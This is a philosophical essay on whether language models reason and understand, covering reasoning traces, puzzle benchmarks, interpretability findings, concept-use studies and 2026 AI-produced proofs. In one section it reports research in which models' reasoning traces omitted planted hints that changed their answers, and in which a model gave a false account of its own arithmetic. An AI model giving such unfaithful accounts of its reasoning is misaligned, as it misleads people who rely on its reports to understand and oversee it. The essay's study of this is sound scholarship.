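A reasoning trace lets a model finish calculations that are too long for a single pass through the network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Suppose you ask a model what a thousand-line program will output, where each line depends on the result of the one before and there is no shortcut. If the network has 100 layers and each can work out one line, a single pass gets no further than line 100. But if the model writes down the result of line 100, the next pass can start there and get to line 200. Real networks don't divide up the work so neatly, but theoretical results that Millière and Buckner cite confirm the general point.

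That explains how the written tokens could help, but the model may not be using them the way their wording suggests. When you do long division on paper, you need each line to work out the next. Millière and Buckner warn that this need not be true of a language model. In some experiments, whether a trace was logically valid had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Some models trained on traces with invalid or nonsensical steps even did better than models trained on correct ones.

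Those models can't have improved by learning to follow the steps as written. Perhaps extra tokens give a network more passes in which to compute, regardless of what the tokens are. In that case, any reasoning would take place in the activations, and the trace would be a poor guide to it. But these results are about what helps in training, so they don't show that the written steps have no effect when a large model works through a hard proof. Researchers can test for an effect by changing a line halfway through a trace and checking whether the later lines and the answer change accordingly, much as changing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board changed its next move.

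### Whether models describe their reasoning correctly

A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something important. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, the trace would have misled a reader about why the model gave that answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

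A model's later explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

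The model could have been calculating even though its explanation was false. The route for the last digit works for any two numbers that end in 6 and 9, so it is more general than remembering that 36 + 59 = 95, though less general than a single procedure for all digits. But the explanation apparently came from text about how people add. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models' reports about themselves generally rest on public information that would support the same claims about some other system, whereas introspection is supposed to give you knowledge of your own states in particular. The addition example fits this argument well, since the model's explanation would have been a good guess about how almost any schoolchild got 95.

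People make similar mistakes. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with reasons that would seem plausible for anyone, which is close to Zakharova's complaint about language models.

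The shoppers might not have been reasoning at all, but people can also make a real inference without being aware of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe Marcus, who goes through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity and then thinks more highly of it than someone who joined a similar one without hazing. If he were only associating the fraternity with the hazing, he should like it less. On their explanation, he believes that he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would go through all that for a mediocre group, so he unconsciously concludes that the group is excellent. If you asked him why he liked the fraternity, he would probably talk about the people in it.

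If misreporting your reasons meant that you hadn't reasoned, much human reasoning would be ruled out too. Even Boghossian's account doesn't have this consequence. He rejects the idea that your reason for a belief is whatever you would give if someone asked. He thinks that what you say may be very good evidence of your reason, but that your reason is whatever actually led you to the belief in the right way. A model's account of its own working is likewise evidence about its reasoning, but at present it is weaker evidence than researchers can get by changing the hint, the trace or the activations and seeing what happens to the answer.

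## What mistakes show about whether a system thinks

Most arguments about whether models reason rely on which questions the models get right and wrong. These arguments need to distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language. Someone who loses track of a sentence because they are tired still knows English.

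Both success and failure on a test can mislead us about whether a system has the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may answer a question correctly because its training text contained something very similar, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, was only responding to small changes in its trainer's posture. Conversely, a child who can add may get a sum wrong because the teacher read out the numbers too fast.

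### Changing a familiar puzzle

To find out whether a model has only memorised an answer, researchers can change the names and objects in a problem but keep its structure. They can also keep the familiar wording but change one detail so that the usual answer is wrong. Ideally, they also give the original and changed problems to people, because if people do worse on the changed version too, the change may have made the problem harder.

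Cappelen and Dever describe a test of this kind. A farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. ChatGPT solved this well-known puzzle. When they said that the boat could hold everything, it gave the same long series of crossings. But when they told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it answered that the farmer could take everything across in one trip. People make similar mistakes. Many who know that Noah built the ark will answer "two" if you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

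Another test asks for the same fact in both directions. In a 2023 study that Cappelen and Dever discuss, GPT-4 answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" This looks like a failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B", but it may be a failure of memory, since people also recall a fact about someone famous more easily when they hear the famous name.

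Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, so we can't infer from the results how a current model would do. Newer models still make elementary mistakes, though. JSO (2026), in *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic*, describes repeatedly asking a paid version of ChatGPT in July 2026 whether a simple argument of the form "p or q; not p; so q" was sound. Its answer changed from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, though it had received no relevant new information. That is a bad sign, but a single conversation can't show how often this happens.

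### Apple's puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks you need at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

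The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well with a few disks but began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the river puzzle is rarer on the web. If so, the model may have relied on similar solutions it had seen.

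Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Models sometimes cut a long list short on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Some of the river puzzles were also impossible. In the river puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, and they usually succeeded, though there were only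 a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible river puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. Their main result still held, because the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. The solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the models could write up to 64,000. They typically made their first wrong move at around move 40, so they hadn't run out of space. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common enough that a model could have memorised one, which weakens the evidence from Lawsen's program test.

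A better defence of the models is that small slips add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are. Its chance of making no mistakes is

0.99^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A model's score on a long puzzle can collapse even if it is equally good at choosing each move, because small errors accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found evidence for this explanation. The researchers asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, but it followed the curve they expected from small random errors adding up. This suggests that the models could carry out the procedure, but not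 reliably enough to finish.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. Perhaps more disks are harder to keep track of. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine types of puzzle. It still reports a sharp collapse, which it attributes to models losing track of the state of the puzzle. Those models have since been succeeded by newer ones. In any case, someone who can prove theorems might still make a mistake while reciting a thousand moves without the puzzle in front of them.

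### How content misleads people and models

People's reasoning depends on what a problem is about as well as on its logical form. In the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same argument about dogs would conclude that dogs are flowers. People are more likely to accept a bad argument like this when they believe its conclusion, and more likely to reject a good one when they don't. Psychologists call these content effects.

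People also make mistakes on the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. They see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. They do much better when each card has a person's drink on one side and age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult.

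In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues gave problems like these to models and people. Both did fairly well on simple inferences, whatever the content. On harder ones, the believability of a conclusion affected how both judged the argument, and both did better on the selection task when it was realistic. Millière and Buckner add that the models tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies that found similar effects across a wider range of logical rules. None of this work covers the models of late 2026, which may be less prone to these effects.

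These results don't show that models reason the way people do. A model could have picked up the bias from human writing, for example. But people can reason despite having the same bias, so the bias doesn't prove that a system can't reason.

### The argument from rationality

A different argument says that language models respond so badly to their evidence that they can't be thinking at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024) set it out in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*:

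1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Stoljar and Zhang's argument would apply even if all of ChatGPT's answers were true. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) explains that, in their view, the model's evidence consists of statistical patterns in text. If the model concludes that bananas are yellow, its premise would have to be something like "the word 'yellow' often follows 'bananas are'", which is about words and not fruit. Stoljar and Zhang think this premise neither entails nor supports the conclusion. The model could correctly infer that "yellow" is a likely next word, but then it would be thinking only about words.

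The claim that thinkers are rational means only that most of their inferences are correct, and Stoljar and Zhang treat this as generally true, not true by definition. It therefore allows for the biases that psychologists have found in people. To defend the claim, they imagine something whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They say it would be better to decide that such a thing isn't a thinker than to credit it with such extreme irrationality. Davidson's view of interpretation is in line with this.

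Their account of the evidence is easier to doubt. Your eyes receive patterns of light, but your evidence that it is raining isn't a belief about patterns of light. Likewise, a model could process patterns of words without having premises about words. Millière and Buckner similarly reply that the argument is much weaker if a model's internal states can represent the world. Patterns of words can also support conclusions about the world. If thousands of people independently describe bananas as yellow, that is a good reason to think they are, provided you have some reason to trust what people write.

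Gottlieb and colleagues instead deny that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who marks an inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Similarly, a lioness may learn that giraffes are safe to attack when they are stuck in deep sand, then misjudge the depth and get kicked. She still made an inference, though a bad one. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models are irrational, they think. This doesn't refute Stoljar and Zhang, who can accept that every bad inference is an inference and still deny that anything could make only bad ones.

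### Thinking by association alone

Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that a system might think without making any inferences. If the word "unscrupulous" makes you think of lawyers, you have had a thought, but you haven't inferred anything. A mind that worked entirely like this would be neither rational nor irrational, so thinkers wouldn't have to be rational. Gottlieb and colleagues don't claim that language models think, but they say that if the models do, they probably think this way.

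Their test for telling inference from association relies on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that reasons can change an inference but not an association. Suppose the smell of a fish dish makes you feel sick because the dish once made you ill. That association may weaken if you keep smelling the dish without getting ill (extinction), or if you come to connect the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning).

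Gottlieb and colleagues think that the ways to change a language model resemble the ways to change associations. If developers train a model only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it will continue "sleep" with "furiously". If they then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop, which looks like extinction. When people give low ratings to answers like "that's a stupid question", training makes the model less likely to produce them, which looks like counterconditioning. Developers can also change how randomly the software picks tokens, but this affects every answer, so it doesn't show what kind of step produced any particular one.

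Conversation seems to be an exception. If you tell a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it can stop saying that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. If you show it that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that something can be your reason for changing your mind only if you believe it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that conversation doesn't change the weights.

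This reply seems too strict. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and a passing judgement could presumably exist in a model's activations. Someone with severe amnesia can change their mind for a good reason today and forget it by tomorrow. The test also seems to misclassify Wu and colleagues' small network, which learned a general procedure for following chains of variables. Only training changed how it handled these chains, so its steps would apparently count as associations. Gottlieb and colleagues offer their test only as evidence about what kind of step a system takes, and looking inside this network gives better evidence.

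### Which mistakes would count against thought

Cappelen and Dever argue that poor performance doesn't show that a system has no mind, and they call the inference the "performance-existence fallacy." Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, but nobody doubts that they think. If aliens with perfect memories concluded that we have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago, they would be wrong.

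Some failures count against an ability. A runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes isn't of Olympic standard. But it is hard to say how many errors would be too many, because you can make anyone's score high or low by choosing easier or harder tasks. The kind of error matters too. Someone who is asked for the capital of Missouri and says "St. Louis" has made an ordinary mistake, while someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" doesn't seem to have understood the question. You might change your mind, though, if you found out that they had misheard it.

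Mistakes on very easy questions are more worrying. If someone says that 1 + 1 is 3, you may doubt that they can add at all. Cappelen and Dever reply that what is easy for us may not be easy for a model. They compare this to the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face that sticks out. People see the illusion even though their visual system works well on the solid faces they normally see. Models may likewise fail when a question is unlike those they were trained to handle.

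That may be right, but you could excuse almost any mistake by saying that the conditions were unusual. A good excuse should let us predict when the mistake will go away. Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that ChatGPT was like a careless student passes this test, because ChatGPT solved the altered river puzzle when they told it to read carefully. They also tried an impossible version, in which the grain would eat the fox. ChatGPT kept switching plans each time they pointed out a problem, and never said that no plan would work, which is a much worse sign. If a model made mistakes like this on many subjects whenever a problem differed slightly from a familiar one, and kept making them when it had clear corrections and room to work through the problem, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't reasoning about those problems. It would be weaker evidence that the model had no thoughts at all,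 since a system might have beliefs and be bad at drawing conclusions from them.

Both sides sometimes apply different standards to people and machines. A sceptic may treat one silly answer from a model as proof that it was never reasoning, but blame tiredness when a person gives one. Someone who believes that models think may excuse a model's failures as carelessness while counting its successes as evidence of thought.

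Tools raise a similar problem. Shojaee and colleagues didn't let models solve the puzzles by running programs, for the same reason that a teacher may ban software from a maths exam. That is reasonable, but a fair comparison would then be with people who have to list the moves without a board. Even under the same standard, a correct answer can be better evidence from a person than from a model. A person who solves a well-known puzzle they have never seen can't have memorised the answer, whereas a model may well have been trained on it, so a newly altered puzzle is a fairer test of both.

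## What it takes to understand something

Someone could memorise the time of every high tide for the coming year without knowing why the tides come about fifty minutes later each day. Someone else can see why. The Moon raises the tides, and it moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, so a harbour takes a little more than a day to come round to it again. Both can say when to launch a boat next Tuesday, but only the second can work out that the daily delay would be longer if the Moon orbited faster.

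Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly think that understanding means grasping connections like these. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect several versions of the idea. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and others describe it as seeing how the parts of a subject are related. Many add that the links must be real, so a neat but false theory of the tides doesn't count. They also expect someone who understands a subject to cope with new cases and answer what-if questions about it. Learning one more fact may not help with that, because you can memorise "the Moon causes the tides" and be unable to use it, much as Carroll's tortoise accepted premise after premise without concluding anything.

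Understanding a subject is also different from understanding a sentence. A six-year-old can understand "The tide is late today" without understanding tides, and an oceanographer who reads no Portuguese can understand tides without understanding a Portuguese sentence about them. The Chinese room argument is about understanding sentences, and a language model could understand those and still understand their subjects no better than the child understands tides.

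### Concepts and facts

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain mechanisms for understanding at three levels: concepts, facts about the world, and principles. A concept lets you recognise the same thing under many descriptions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco".

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for concepts in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a list of up to 34 million. One feature was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it was also active for mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and for a picture of it.

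A feature like that might stand for bridges in general, or for famous sights. To check, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about a thousand passages by how well they matched the proposed meaning. The passages that activated the feature most strongly were essentially all about the Golden Gate Bridge, while similar bridges and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own ratings class a typical passage where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest activations describes only the extreme cases.

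The researchers also turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* adds that the model recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross. So the feature does affect what the model writes. But the experiment doesn't show what the feature does at the low levels the critic is worried about, because the setting was so far outside the normal range.

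Beckmann and Queloz think that having a concept also involves connecting it to others, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried". Anthropic found that in its model Claude, the features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* are close to the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the model groups San Francisco things together, but not that it grasps how they are related.

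Facts supply some of those relations. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified picture, when the bridge feature is strongly active, the network's weights add "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" to the numbers for the current token. Experiments that interfere with the network confirm that it recalls many facts in roughly this way. Beckmann and Queloz call this an understanding of the state of the world, though a store of separate links sounds more like the memorised tide table. Their example of Othello-GPT is better, because a version trained on expert games chose moves partly based on distant squares that didn't affect which moves were legal.

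### A network that found a general method

The best evidence of a grasp of principles comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. In the network's task, the numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12.

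A neural network trained on addition soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, which is what you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues examined the network and found that it was now turning numbers into angles and adding the angles.

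Each hour on an ordinary clock is 30° of turn, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The wrapping around takes care of itself. The network doesn't store angles in degrees but works with their sines and cosines, which it combines using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

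For 210° and 240° these give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the total. 3 gets the top score of 1, but 2 and 4 are only 30° away and get 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would get 0.998. The network widens these gaps by doing the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. The table shows how one extra circle, turning five times as fast, would help on a twelve-hour clock.

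| Candidate for 7 + 8 | Ordinary circle | Circle turning five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The right answer now scores twice as much as its closest rivals, 1 and 5.

The change was less sudden than the test scores suggest. Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the circle method had been developing while the network still relied on memorised sums. The training also penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised sums, and test accuracy jumped during that removal. A simpler kind of network than the transformer, studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), also learns the circle method. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition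 in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit satisfies the main conditions that epistemologists set for explanatory understanding. It relies on real facts of geometry, replaces thousands of separate sums with one procedure, and works on sums that were not in the network's training data. That judgment seems too generous, since a pocket calculator also adds by a general method. The network did learn its method from examples, but that doesn't settle whether it understands the method. If understanding includes answering what-if questions, the network has hardly any. It can't work out 7 + 8 on a ten-hour clock, let alone explain why its method works. It does have a single procedure in place of many facts, which may well be one ingredient of understanding.

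Beckmann and Queloz do not think a model with mechanisms like this understands everything it talks about. They describe large models as a "motley mix" of general methods, memorised passages and crude shortcuts, with little to coordinate them. In one experiment they cite, Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases.

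### Right definitions and wrong examples

If different mechanisms handle different questions, a model might explain an idea correctly and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

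They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a subject in only a few ways. Nobody can check every haiku a student might write, but a student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get all of them wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough. If models can misunderstand in ways that no person would, they may pass the same exam without understanding the subject.

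Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and were correct 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. Their failure rate at judging whether something was an example was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so about 28% of those answers were wrong.

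This gap is real, but it is hard to know how surprising it is, because the study didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. That is convincing when a model's attempted rhyme doesn't rhyme, but less so for the questions about psychological biases in Reddit posts, where someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with the experts about whether a stranger has committed it. Rhyme may also be hard for a model for reasons that have little to do with the concept, since it processes text as tokens and doesn't hear the words.

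They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write out their reasoning. However, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using the concepts it had defined, so a model can be consistent and still misapply concepts. All these models are now old, and the size of the gap in current ones may be very different.

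The study does show that a definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a student. In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, Van Dijk (2025) extends Dennett's approach and treats understanding as something we attribute because doing so helps us predict behaviour. When a student defines a haiku correctly, we can usually predict that they will recognise one. The same prediction was much less reliable for the models in the study.

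### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Some people would say that a system could score perfectly on every such test and still lack some part of understanding. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, which depends on what a system can reliably do, from the human-like kind that comes with a body and experience. Someone who has read every book about seasickness may not know something that anyone who has been seasick knows. On the epistemologists' account, experience could matter because it supplies connections that are hard to get otherwise. It should then matter less for prime numbers than for seasickness, which makes mathematics a good place to look for understanding in a machine.

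In October and November 2026, AI produced proofs of several famous conjectures. They included the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and VP ≠ VNP, which says that some quantities can't be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. All three proofs came with code that the program Lean could check.

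Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why, and mathematicians know little more than that about the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code was about the right statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is.

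Many of them find this unsatisfying. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and the mathematician James Maynard said that people really wanted to know why it was true. William Thurston said in a 1994 essay, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems. Terence Tao compared the new proof to strip-mining, which gets everything out of the ground and leaves the landscape barren. De Toffoli and Duede say that even a proof people could follow would be only part of mathematics, which also involves inventing concepts and asking new questions.

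These complaints are about what people have learned, and Claude might understand a proof that no person does. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, borrowed an image that suggests otherwise, in which Alpöge found the proof in a library of every possible book and took it off the shelf. But finding the right book is the hard part. If each of the 17 million lines of code had offered only two choices, there would have been 2^17,000,000 possible versions, or about 10^5,100,000. Lean can reject invalid steps, but it can't identify which valid ones are useful. Something else must have guided the search, and it is hard to see what could have done so without some grasp of how the ideas fit together.

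Alpöge's own account supports this. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge explains that an older proof of a similar theorem depends on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. The plan was to use a chain of transformations in its place, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. This looks like the kind of connection that epistemologists have in mind. The method also extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, so its use isn't limited to one problem. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which training fixes in place, from the "fluid" kind, which finds a new principle when a problem calls for one. These proofs are some evidence of fluid understanding, whereas the small network has at most the crystallised kind.

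It is less clear whether Claude found any new principles. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new link between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Maynard thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains a conceptual breakthrough or mostly uses existing techniques. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof of that conjecture introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports.

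On the other side, Alpöge has said that the Riemann code is "full of garbage" and that he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. If understanding means explaining many facts with a few principles, a proof like that shows it poorly, though people's first proofs can be messy too. Questioning Claude about the proof, as examiners question a doctoral student, would be more informative. Some functions resemble Riemann's in many ways but don't obey his hypothesis. A mathematician who understood the proof could say which step fails for them, and could probably cut much of the rest.

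## Whether a thinker must be conscious, alive or have its own aims

Suppose Claude could answer every question an examiner asked about its proof. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood anything, because they think nothing can have thoughts unless it is conscious, is alive or has aims of its own. Better answers wouldn't change their minds, so the dispute is mostly about whether a thinker needs any of these things.

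### Consciousness as the source of content

Some years after the Chinese room, Searle argued that mental content depends on consciousness. He starts from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the mental state's aspectual shape. Someone who has never heard of H2O can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, though they are the same stuff. *The ontology of aspectual shape* (Kurthen and Linke, 2010) sets out the rest of the argument. Searle holds that a third-person description, such as a description of neurons, can't explain aspectual shape. But he thinks that while a belief is unconscious, it consists only of neurons. So it can have an aspectual shape only because it could become conscious. On this view, a computer that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, whatever its activations tracked.

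The philosopher Uriah Kriegel points out that Searle makes two claims here. The first is that only a being that could have conscious states with content can have any states with content. The second is that each unconscious state with content must itself be potentially conscious.

Psychologists attribute many mental states to people who aren't aware of having them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions unconscious perception, language processing, attitudes, motives and biases. Damage to the brain's visual areas can leave people with blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can often point to an object there.

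Searle can accept some of this. A person may become aware of an unconscious motive in therapy, and he can say that in blindsight an injury blocks a state that would otherwise be conscious. But he can't accept rules of grammar that nobody could become aware of, though many linguists think we follow such rules whenever we speak. He says that only neural processes are involved there. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, report that cognitive scientists have generally found his argument underwhelming, because theories that conflict with it have been so successful.

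These cases count against the claim about states but not the claim about thinkers, since people with blindsight are conscious. A thought experiment by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini is a better test of the claim about thinkers. They devised it to ask whether wellbeing requires consciousness, according to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*. It also works for belief. A being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences gains one permanent experience, of a uniform white field. It is hard to believe that this would take it from having no beliefs about the weather to having thousands. Searle could answer that its beliefs about the weather still couldn't become conscious, but that answer relies on the claim about states.

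The argument for that claim also has gaps. Fodor and Lepore say it amounts to Searle's inability to think of anything else that could distinguish real content from fake content. Theories of selected function, like the one about the frog and the fly, at least offer an alternative. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that potential consciousness is no substitute for actual consciousness. If only experience can give a belief its aspectual shape, the possibility of experiencing it later doesn't seem to give it one now.

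Prata (2022) raises a related problem in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*. Searle treats an unconscious state as a disposition to produce conscious ones, which makes it hard to see how its content could help cause anything else. Yet if you walked to the kitchen for water with your mind on something else, the way you think of water would still help explain why you went to the tap. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces Searle's argument to the assumption that having a point of view requires being conscious, which is close to what he set out to show.

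Other philosophers keep the main idea without relying on Searle's argument. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, content comes from experience rather than from causal relations or functional roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* explains that Kriegel describes consciousness as the "source" of content and Adam Pautz calls the approach "consciousness first". The theory is plausible for some mental states. When you see a red ball, what the experience is like seems enough to make it an experience of something red and round, whatever your evolutionary history.

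Its defenders disagree about unconscious beliefs. Galen Strawson denies that they strictly have content. That is consistent, but it means that when you think about something else, you either stop believing Paris is in France or have a belief that isn't about Paris. Others say that unconscious states get their content indirectly from conscious ones. Kriegel, for example, says that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. But an ideal interpreter could presumably assign content to the states of a coding agent too. A defender who replies that only conscious beings can have such content would have to explain why, as Searle did. Or they can allow that machines have this indirect content, which would give a machine's beliefs the same kind of content as most of yours.

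### Life and bodies

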